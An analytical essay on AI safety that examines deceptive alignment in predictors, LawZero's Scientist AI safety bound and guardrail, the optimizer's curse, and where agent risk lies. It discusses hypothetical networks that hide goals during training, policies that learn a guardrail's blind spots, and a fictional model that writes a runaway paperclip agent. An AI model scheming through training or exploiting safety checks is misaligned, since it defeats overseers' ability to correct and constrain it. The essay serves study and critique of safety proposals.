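In 2019, Hubinger and others described how a network might come to hide its aims during training. Suppose that part of a network has a goal of its own and knows that training changes networks that perform badly. It would perform well for as long as training lasts and pursue its goal afterwards. Their examples were agents trained by reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, adapt the argument to networks that learn to predict what people would do, and then try to refute it. (Hutter is also the author of AIXI.)

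They first reply that, to scheme, the hidden part must believe its choices affect a world that continues after the current calculation. During training, its choices affect only the rest of that calculation. The belief that its influence ends with the calculation is simpler and fits everything it has observed. The network may know a great deal about the Earth, since it has to predict people who live there, but that knowledge doesn't cover what would happen on Earth if the hidden part acted differently.

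Cohen and Hutter's argument is reasonable for a plain imitator but weaker for LawZero's predictor, which has to learn what would follow from publishing each possible answer. If that training succeeds, the network will contain an accurate model of how its outputs affect the world. A hidden part with a goal could then use that model, which Cohen and Hutter expected such a part to lack.

Cohen and Hutter's second reply is that training would gradually remove the hidden part. While it is behaving well, it only approves predictions made by another part of the network. A fixed "yes" would do this equally well, so training should put those parameters to better use. They don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on the network's design, and the two parts might share parameters. Even then, they expect similar pressure to remove the hidden part.

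The reply is strongest if the hidden planner does nothing to improve predictions. Yudkowsky argued earlier that planning could help, because good prediction sometimes requires deciding what to think about, and those decisions serve the goal of predicting accurately. He worried that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power. Cohen and Hutter answer that this goal is either met or missed by the time the calculation ends, so control over anything outside the computer would not help. That seems right if training scores each prediction separately against fixed data, but it would be much less convincing if the developers also rewarded good results weeks after release.

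### Predicting people who have aims

A predictor with no aims of its own can still produce text that serves somebody's aims. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that a language model often behaves like an agent when it generates text, because it imitates humans, who are agents. For example, if a model is given the first half of a fraudster's email, the most accurate continuation is the rest of that email.

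Yudkowsky has argued that a system able to simulate a person reasoning about how to reach a goal must contain the ability to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter reply that this ability isn't dangerous by itself because it only produces a plan. For example, a simulated manager might plan to manufacture computers by sending emails and paying suppliers, but the plan remains data in the computer's memory unless something sends the emails.

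Their more general argument is that no human has ever gained control of humanity, so a system that did so would be a very poor imitation of a human. They apply this to a scenario by the writer Gwern Branwen, in which a language model starts treating its own output as a story about a superintelligence that takes over the world. A human author can write that the character succeeds but doesn't know a plan that would work, so a model imitating that author wouldn't produce one either.

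This argument limits the danger but still allows for serious harm, since people commit fraud and sabotage, and accurate imitations of them could too. Cohen and Hutter claim only that imitators probably won't cause human extinction. They explicitly exclude systems trained by reinforcement learning to be as competent as possible, and many developers of language models now add such training.

Cohen and Hutter also discuss a stranger possibility, raised by Paul Christiano, which applies to predictors like AIXI's that weigh every program able to reproduce the data. One such program might describe a universe whose inhabitants broadcast exactly the data seen so far. They would do this so that the predictor relies on their program, then slip in a false prediction that serves their interests. Cohen and Hutter answer that the inhabitants would need some way of choosing which world to imitate, and a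 program that makes the same choice without them would be simpler. If describing the inhabitants took 50 extra bits, their program would have only 2⁻⁵⁰ times the weight of the simpler one. It is disputed whether the inhabitants really add to the program's length, and nobody can compute the answer.

### The Scientist AI predictor

LawZero has proposed a predictor that is meant to avoid all of these dangers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the safety case. Cohen co-wrote it, so his paper with Hutter isn't independent support for the safety case.

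The predictor takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its target is the *posterior*, the probability that follows by Bayes' rule from a broad set of starting assumptions and a fixed dataset.

Before training, a program marks which statements in the data are claims that someone made. If a web page says that the Earth is flat, the training data record that the page said so on a certain date. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements go in as facts. The predictor then has to explain why somebody made each claim, and one explanation it must consider is that the claim is true. A million flat-Earth pages would teach it about the people who write them without necessarily changing its estimate of the Earth's shape. Users ask their questions in the form reserved for facts, so the answer should be what the evidence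 supports and not what a person would say, which is the main protection against reproducing human aims.

As in earlier versions of Scientist AI, training never rewards an answer for its effects. The data are fixed in advance, and the developers are not allowed to choose a version of the predictor because its published answers had good effects, or because they expect them to. The predictor still learns to forecast the effects of its answers, but those forecasts are scored only by how close they are to the posterior. This would remove the pressure that favoured the bank run.

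Finally, a scaffold uses the predictor as a *guardrail*. Before releasing an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm compared with giving no answer, and it withholds the answer if the increase is too large. If the harm is the bank's failure, the odds of failure are 3 to 7 with no forecast and 99 to 1 after a forecast of 99%, which is 231 times as high. The guardrail would block that forecast but allow a forecast of 5%, which lowers the odds.

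### The safety bound

A predictor counts as dangerous if its answers, taken together and with the guardrail in place, raise the odds of the harm by more than a limit set by the designers. The main theorem concerns the probability that training produces one:

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

To define the two terms, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss, which measures how far a predictor is from the posterior.

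- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the share of dangerous predictors in the worst band, when the network's parameters are random and training hasn't begun.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of any band.

If at most one in a trillion predictors in each band is dangerous, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. Within each band, the dangerous share after training is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed the same figure. The bound holds at every step of training, including before the predictor gets close to the posterior, when it might already be dangerous.

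The theorem requires only that $C_{\text{bad}}$ be finite. If it were a trillion in the example, the bound would be 1 and would say nothing. The safety case therefore depends on the steps that nobody has proved:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The bound follows if $C_{\text{bad}}$ is finite | Proved |
| The exact posterior doesn't favour one future over another that the starting assumptions treat as equivalent | Proved |
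| Dangerous predictors are rare in every band | Informal argument |
| Training doesn't greatly increase their share | Informal argument |
| The predictor gets close to the posterior on the questions people ask | Assumed |
| With the exact posterior, the guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable | Assumed |
| A program can mark claims correctly | Required, with no algorithm given |

The guardrail needs its own assumption because many answers could each pass the check and still add up to a large risk. The definition of danger also relies on the posterior's estimate of harm. If the data contain no evidence of a hazard, a predictor that causes it doesn't count as dangerous.

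### Are dangerous predictors rare?

The argument that a predictor would rarely be dangerous on its own is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) compares this to winning at Go. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs about 100 good moves, random play succeeds with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰, so winning takes about 664 bits of selection.

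Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

That figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose that 1% of the predictors in some band generally underrate the harm of flattery. They would make most of the 10,000 errors for the same reason, and the dangerous share would be closer to 1%. Bengio and colleagues call their calculation illustrative and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also argue that a broad bias would raise a predictor's loss and so tend to move it to another band. But the simple bound uses the worst band, so moving biased predictors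 between bands doesn't fix it. A refined version in their appendix weights each band by how likely training is to be in it, so a broad bias would matter less if training soon left the bands where it is common.

The argument also applies only to harms that require many errors or very large ones. The bank run requires only one published answer and one badly wrong estimate of the harm that answer would do. Predictors that make a single mistake of this kind may not be rare.

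It is also difficult to measure what share of accurate predictors are dangerous. A network with random parameters almost never predicts well, so generating random networks and checking them won't work. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors with similar losses, and using sampling methods from statistical physics. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, though a search that turned up none wouldn't prove it.

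### Does training favour them?

Like dangerous predictors, accurate predictors are extremely rare among random networks, but training still finds accurate ones because it rewards accuracy. So the rarity of dangerous predictors offers protection only if training rewards nothing that is correlated with danger.

Bengio and colleagues argue that any link between how dangerous a predictor is and a feature visible to training, such as the size of its gradients, would be accidental, since training contains no signal about the effects of answers. Their appendix measures the link by how much more common dangerous predictors are among those that share such a feature. They expect this increase to depend on the number of coordinated errors the harm requires, which should be tiny compared with the number of questions the predictor can answer. They don't prove this, but they propose testing whether, among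 predictors with similar losses, such features identify the ones that behave dangerously in a substitute task.

Planning seems the most plausible link between predictive skill and danger. Predicting people well probably requires some ability to work out plans, and networks can learn to look ahead without a search program. Such a network would still need an aim, but it would already have much of the machinery of a dangerous predictor, so acquiring the aim might not require thousands of separate coincidences.

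The formal version of "no reward for effects" also has a gap. It requires training to treat two futures alike if the starting assumptions don't distinguish between them. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The predictor publishes the chance of an upward move, and any figure from 25% to 75% becomes the true chance, so every forecast in that range is self-consistent. A predictor could therefore use its forecasts to steer the number. If it treats up and down symmetrically, it can't steer toward +5 from every starting point, because it would have to steer just as strongly toward −5. But it can steer toward zero, because swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged.

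The requirement applies to the training process, and a partly trained predictor may still make lopsided errors. Bengio and colleagues admit that the requirement is hard to verify from a system's behaviour, and that its exact relation to the informal rule remains to be worked out.

### Can the claim-marking step be built?

In principle, a program can easily mark most text by recording who said what, without deciding whether it is true. Teaching the predictor what it means to mark a statement as fact is harder. Mathematics and laboratory science have many statements that a program could safely mark this way, but politics and psychology have few. In those fields, the predictor must learn what "this is true" means mostly from how well a claim's being true would explain what people say.

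When an audience member asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named the risk that statements about these unobserved facts drift from their normal meaning, and said he couldn't completely rule it out. If "this action is harmless" came to mean something like "people would call this action harmless", the guardrail would present human opinion as fact. Bengio and colleagues propose checking whether answers stay consistent across paraphrases, translations and contradictions. These checks would catch drift that made answers inconsistent, but a predictor that consistently reported what people believe could pass many of them.

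Another questioner worried that attackers who knew the method could plant false data. Bengio replied that anything uncertain would be recorded as a claim. This limits the damage from ordinary web pages, since a planted falsehood becomes a true record that somebody said it. It doesn't protect against an attacker who corrupts the marking program or a source it relies on for measurements. Bengio and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

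In this design, the predictor must learn only from marked data, so developers can't start from an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues still think experiments on such models could provide useful evidence. They claim that a predictor trained from scratch could in principle match a language model's predictive ability with the same data and computation, but they haven't tested this.

Even if every assumption holds, the result covers only danger that arises within a single predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse by people, the safety of agents built on the predictor, and harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computation. They also leave open whether the guarantee holds when several predictors interact.

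## If anyone can attach a planner, where does the risk lie?

LawZero's safety case covers the predictor but not agents that other people build around it. Those who worry about such agents disagree about which part makes them dangerous. Some blame the predictor, because it is the part that is hard to get. Others blame the search for high-scoring plans, whether a program or a person carries out the plans. A third group thinks the danger begins only when someone combines the parts and lets the resulting system act.

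### The expensive part and the cheap part

Training a leading language model takes a huge amount of computation, while mini-SWE-agent turns one into a capable software agent with about 100 lines of code. If that is typical, nobody can control who writes such code, and training a strong predictor creates most of the danger.

*LLMs as a planning overhang*, an essay last edited in July 2024, argues that if strong forecasting and planning tools exist before AI agents do, an agent with its own aims can query them and skip the clumsy stage. Many people had expected the first agents to be clumsy, which would have given everyone time to learn how to handle them. The essay concludes that researchers should perhaps develop agents faster and tools more slowly. It also counts some safety research as harmful, because raising a model's planning from slightly below human level to human level helps people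 little but helps a future agent a great deal.

That advice is out of date, since companies now sell agents built on their strongest models. The essay's tools also include planners, so the essay supports worrying about stored competence in general more than about forecasts.

People may not leave a predictor as it is if they gain by attaching a planner. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that they do gain, partly for economic reasons. A human who approves each action slows everything down. If a trader's approval takes up half the time of each decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. The human may also stop improving the decisions. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*,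 a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly says that AI companies are building agents because their users want them.

The second gain is in learning, since a system that can act can choose its own data. Suppose a cable breaks above some load between 0 and 1,000 kg, and a model has to find the limit to within 1 kg. This takes about 2,000 tests on average if the loads are chosen at random, but only ten if the model picks each load to halve the remaining range. The essay adds that an agent can always decline to act and just answer questions, so with enough training it should never do worse than a tool.

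The economic argument supports the view that somebody will attach a planner. The argument about learning partly undermines the idea that a planner is easy to add, because it implies that some of the competence comes from acting. In the essay's example, a collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips for a tool to learn from. Bengio offered an answer to this in a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. He said that a predictor can learn from recordings of what other agents did, and can estimate how much a proposed experiment would reveal. Choosing experiments then becomes a separate step, and a guardrail can block the harmful ones.

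### When is the wrapper cheap?

A short wrapper is enough only if good proposals are already available. AlphaGo Zero had a perfect predictor from the start and still had to learn from millions of games how to guide its search. Byravan and colleagues' simulated humanoid could hardly walk backward without learned proposals, even with an exact simulator.

Language models are different because they learned from text written by people who were making plans. The same network that predicts the result of an action can also suggest the action. The argument that a planner is easy to add is therefore mostly right about language models, but it is misleading to call the part that is hard to build a predictor. Anyone who steals the network also gets its learned ability to suggest actions.

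LawZero's predictor falls in between. It returns the probability that a statement is true, so a user has to supply the candidate plans. An ordinary language model could generate them, but choosing among a million of its suggestions would add at most about 20 bits of selection. The design also includes its own proposer, which Bengio and colleagues call the "Explainer". This learned model suggests unobserved statements relevant to a question, such as a sketch of a proof, for the predictor to evaluate. A user hoping to get a plan might tell the system that a project succeeded and ask for an explanation. The Explainer would probably favour ordinary plans, for the same reason that conditioning on success does, but it may still be of some use.

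Even where the predictor is the bottleneck, it may not stay scarce. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of at least four each year. If that continued, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Restricting access to a particular system would then delay others from getting its capabilities by a few years. The restriction could be useful for longer in contests such as cyber-defence, where an older model may be unable to compete with current ones.

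### Answers that are dangerous because they are good

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* describes a fictional text predictor that has no wants, no memory between calls, and only enough depth for about ten seconds' worth of human thought. A user asks it for a better way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. The model outputs a short script that prompts the same model for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all the code.

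The user reads the script and doesn't run it. The essay then describes what might have happened if they had. Copies of the model detect that nobody is coordinating them, write programs to track one another's work, and grow into a system that relentlessly pursues paperclips. No part of the original model had this goal, and it wrote an agent because an agent was a good answer to the question.

The essay argues that the danger comes from being extremely good at general tasks, which brings dangerous options within reach. Forbidding particular answers doesn't help much. If the user bans the model from calling itself, it can recommend another company's model. If the user asks only for advice about a factory, the best advice may be a technology that anyone could turn into a weapon. The essay also distinguishes its view from Yudkowsky's, which it reads as focused on search. In the essay's example,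 most of the selection happened earlier, when training shaped the model to give good answers. So this position has to cover amortized planning as well as decision-time search.

*Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. Someone asks a tool for the most effective plan using only the resources they control. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most effective, so the best plan may be to use it as an agent.

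The first step of the paperclip story now looks ordinary, since programs that call a language model in a loop are common and a model could learn to write one by imitation. The later steps need answers far better than people give, and the essay concedes that nothing in training a model to predict what people write aims at such answers. The paperclip argument is stronger for models trained to succeed at tasks, because that training favours whatever works.

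### The optimizer's curse

Searching harder has another drawback, no matter who carries out the plan. A planner that picks the plan with the highest forecast tends to pick one whose forecast is too high, an effect called the *optimizer's curse*.

Suppose $n$ plans are equally good, and the predictor scores each with an independent, normally distributed error that has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. None of the forecasts is biased, but the winner is the plan with the largest error. On average the planner overrates it by

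$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \epsilon_i\big] = c_n\,\sigma, \qquad c_{10} \approx 1.5, \quad c_{1{,}000} \approx 3.2, \quad c_{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 4.9$$

If forecasts of the delivery van's travel time have a standard error of 5 minutes, the route with the shortest forecast among ten equally fast routes will take about 8 minutes longer than forecast. Among a million such routes, it will take about 24 minutes longer.

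Real plans differ in quality. If their true values also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation $\tau$, a fraction $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of the winner's apparent advantage is real. This fraction is one half when quality and error vary equally. More search still finds better plans on average, though they are not as good as they look. In this form, the curse gives little support to the claim that search is dangerous.

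Rare, large errors are much worse. Suppose the predictor is right about every plan except one in 10,000, which would be a disaster but gets the highest score. A planner that compares 10 random plans picks a disaster 0.1% of the time. With 1,000 plans it does so 9.5% of the time, and with a million it is practically certain to. The same figures apply if the predictor is perfect but the objective leaves out something important, and one plan in 10,000 scores highest by ruining it. A safety test that tries only a few plans would probably miss either fault.

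Errors are seldom independent across plans. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the average overrating falls to $c_n\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$, which at $\rho = 0.75$ is half its value for independent errors. An error that affects all plans equally doesn't change which one the planner chooses, but it can make the whole set look worth trying when the right choice is to do nothing. Checking the chosen plan with the same predictor will repeat the mistake. A second predictor with independent errors would give an unbiased estimate for that plan, as long as it wasn't used to make the choice.

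Limiting the search to familiar plans helps because predictors are usually more accurate about them. Suppose a predictor's ratings of 1,000 familiar plans have errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the planner adds ten unfamiliar plans whose ratings have errors with a standard deviation of 5. If all the plans are equally good, the planner will choose an unfamiliar one about 95% of the time, and the average overrating of the chosen plan rises from 3.2 to 7.7. This fits what He and colleagues found in MuZero, whose learned policy kept the search on paths where the model was more reliable. But a planner confined to familiar plans won't find an unfamiliar cure.

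### Weak and strong parts combined

This table uses the same model to show how the predictor and planner interact. The plans' true quality has a standard deviation of 1. The weak predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 3, and the strong predictor's 0.3. The weak planner compares 10 plans, and the strong one a million. "Gain" is how much better the chosen plan is than an average one. The examples illustrate the type of system, and the numbers are not measurements of them.

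| | Weak planner | Strong planner |
|---|---|---|
| Weak predictor | A dispatcher's program compares ten routes by straight-line distance. Gain 0.5, overrated by 4.4. Main hazard: ordinary bad advice. | A long search uses a learned model far outside its training data. Gain 1.5, overrated by 13.8. Main hazard: great confidence in plans that work only in the model. |
| Strong predictor | A doctor asks an accurate oracle about ten drugs. Gain 1.5, overrated by 0.1. Main hazard: somebody else brings better candidates, for a worse purpose. | AlphaGo Zero combines exact rules with a guided search. Gain 4.7, overrated by 0.4. Main hazard: success at an objective that leaves out something important. |

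A weak predictor with a strong planner chooses plans about as good as those chosen by a strong predictor with a weak planner. Both combinations deliver a gain of 1.5, but the first forecasts 15.4 and the second 1.6. Anyone who trusts the first forecast may accept drawbacks that outweigh the plan's actual gain.

The two also differ in how easily they could improve. Someone with the accurate oracle can triple the gain by finding more candidates, which may take only an afternoon with a language model. Improving on the strong planner's results requires a better predictor, and that could take years of research. This is the strongest argument for guarding the predictor, though it assumes that a million sensible candidates are easy to generate.

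### Permission to act

AlphaGo Zero is in the most capable cell of the table, but it can do little harm because it can only play Go. The same combination could do much more harm if it had access to bank accounts and computer networks. Those who hold the third position therefore focus on what the complete system is allowed to do without asking. The paperclip story supports them, since the script does nothing unless someone runs it, and the story's author admits that it is easier to decline to run the code when no agent is trying to get it run. Karnofsky relied on the same point in 2012 when he distinguished between reporting a plan and executing it.

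Gwern objects that people rarely keep this kind of control. The more reliable a tool seems, the less carefully its users check each answer, and eventually they may lack the skill to check at all. A tool can also affect the world through its users. Google Maps only gives directions, but so many drivers follow them that it changes the traffic. The bank-run forecast had a similar effect, so allowing a system to publish its predictions sometimes allows it to change what happens.

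Requiring a human to approve every action protects people only if the human has the time and knowledge to refuse. *AI Safety* recommends adding varied and partly independent controls to the predictor's assessments. The optimizer's curse is a reason to insist on that independence, because a check that shares the predictor's errors will tend to approve the plans that those errors made look good.

### Building an agent from an honest predictor

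Bengio thinks a safe enough predictor would make the wrapper much less worrying. He told Wiblin in an interview recorded in April 2026 that he had overemphasized avoiding agency in earlier presentations. LawZero's first product would be a guardrail for other companies' agents, and society would have to choose how much risk that guardrail should allow.

The later, more ambitious step is to turn the predictor into an agent. The system would estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and build a policy from those estimates. Wiblin pointed out that critics had used this possibility to argue against the proposal, since it shows how easily someone could turn an oracle into an agent. Bengio replied that the conversion can keep the safety properties if the developers control the whole process.

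His main concern is a policy that learns to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in 1,000, and a policy tries 1,000 harmful variants. If the errors are independent, at least one gets through 63% of the time. Bengio proposes two remedies:

- The network estimates how far it can trust each of its own answers, and the system rejects actions whose harm it can't judge reliably.
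- The same network serves as policy and guardrail, and the developers train both together, so that the policy doesn't push into areas where the guardrail is uncertain.

The first remedy works only when the network assigns low confidence to its mistakes, because a confident mistake passes both the forecast and the confidence check. The second avoids setting two separately trained systems against each other, but it makes the policy and the guardrail less independent, since the same false belief could lead the policy to favour an action and the guardrail to approve it. Bengio expects the resulting agent to have only a vanishingly small chance of achieving any harmful goal that a random network couldn't achieve by luck. The safety bound he and his colleagues have published covers only the predictor, so it doesn't establish this claim about agents.

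The first product has a different weakness. The near-term plan is to use it to guard agents that other companies have trained, often by reinforcement learning. If that training includes feedback about which actions the guardrail blocks, the agents could learn its blind spots. Bengio calls a fully adversarial contest hopeless, because no guardrail is perfect and a smart enough policy will find a way past it. He presents the near-term version as a partial measure to gain time.

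Experiments on other predictive guardrails also give reason for caution. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used seven models and two safety environments to test language-model agents that forecast the consequences of actions with a world model before taking them. Giving prediction a larger role did not steadily improve safety, and it made the agents much more expensive to run and sometimes reduced how many tasks they completed. Safety forecasts were considerably worse over long horizons than over short ones.

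The most informative test replaced the forecasts with corrupted ones, and some of the safety gains remained. Those gains can't have come from the content of the forecasts. Perhaps the extra step made the agents more cautious. In other cases, the forecast passed a local check for accuracy, but the agent still violated the safety rules.

LawZero's design should avoid this last problem, because a program compares the predicted harm with the threshold and the agent doesn't decide how to use the forecast. Poor long-range forecasts are a more serious problem for the design. An action that looks harmless over three steps may cause harm on the thirtieth, and a guardrail that accounts for its uncertainty that far ahead would have to block many useful actions.

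According to Wiblin's summary, critics also raise practical objections. They argue that the approach would be less technically solid in practice, and that it may arrive too late because leading models improve so fast and cost so much to match. Wiblin also asked Bengio whether an agent built this way would be any good at ordinary tasks, since earlier language models knew a great deal but struggled to use a web page. Bengio proposed training on records of what agents did and what followed. He expects the agent to need about as much computation as the best current models, which is more than LawZero can afford. Retraining an existing model with the new objective would be cheaper, but he accepts that this loses the mathematical guarantee.

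Success would not rule out misuse either. Bengio acknowledges that someone could remove the guardrail or tell the agent to fend for itself. He now thinks a small group is more likely to use AI to seize power than people are to lose control of AI by accident, and he wants international agreements alongside the technical work.

### What to evaluate, restrict or make safe

| Main source of risk | Evaluate | Restrict | Make safe |
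|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor | What it can do with the best proposals and planner that testers can find | Access to the network and the number of queries | Training, so that it has no aims and forecasts honestly |
| The search for high-scoring plans | Rare plans that the predictor or the objective badly overrates | The number and strangeness of candidates | The objective, with a penalty for uncertain forecasts |
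| The combination and its permissions | The complete agent, with the tools it will really have | Money, networks and actions without approval | Independent checks and a way to undo mistakes |

How a company releases its system determines which of these measures it can use. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can limit queries, filter plans and withhold tools. If it publishes the network for download, it gives up control over the search and the permissions, because any user can write a new wrapper. The company can then rely only on what it did in training and what it learned before release, so its tests need to assume a much better planner than its own.

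A small test can badly understate the risk. A model that fails at a dangerous task 100 times in a row may still succeed once in every 1,000 attempts, and that rate is enough for someone who can generate thousands of attempts and recognise a success.
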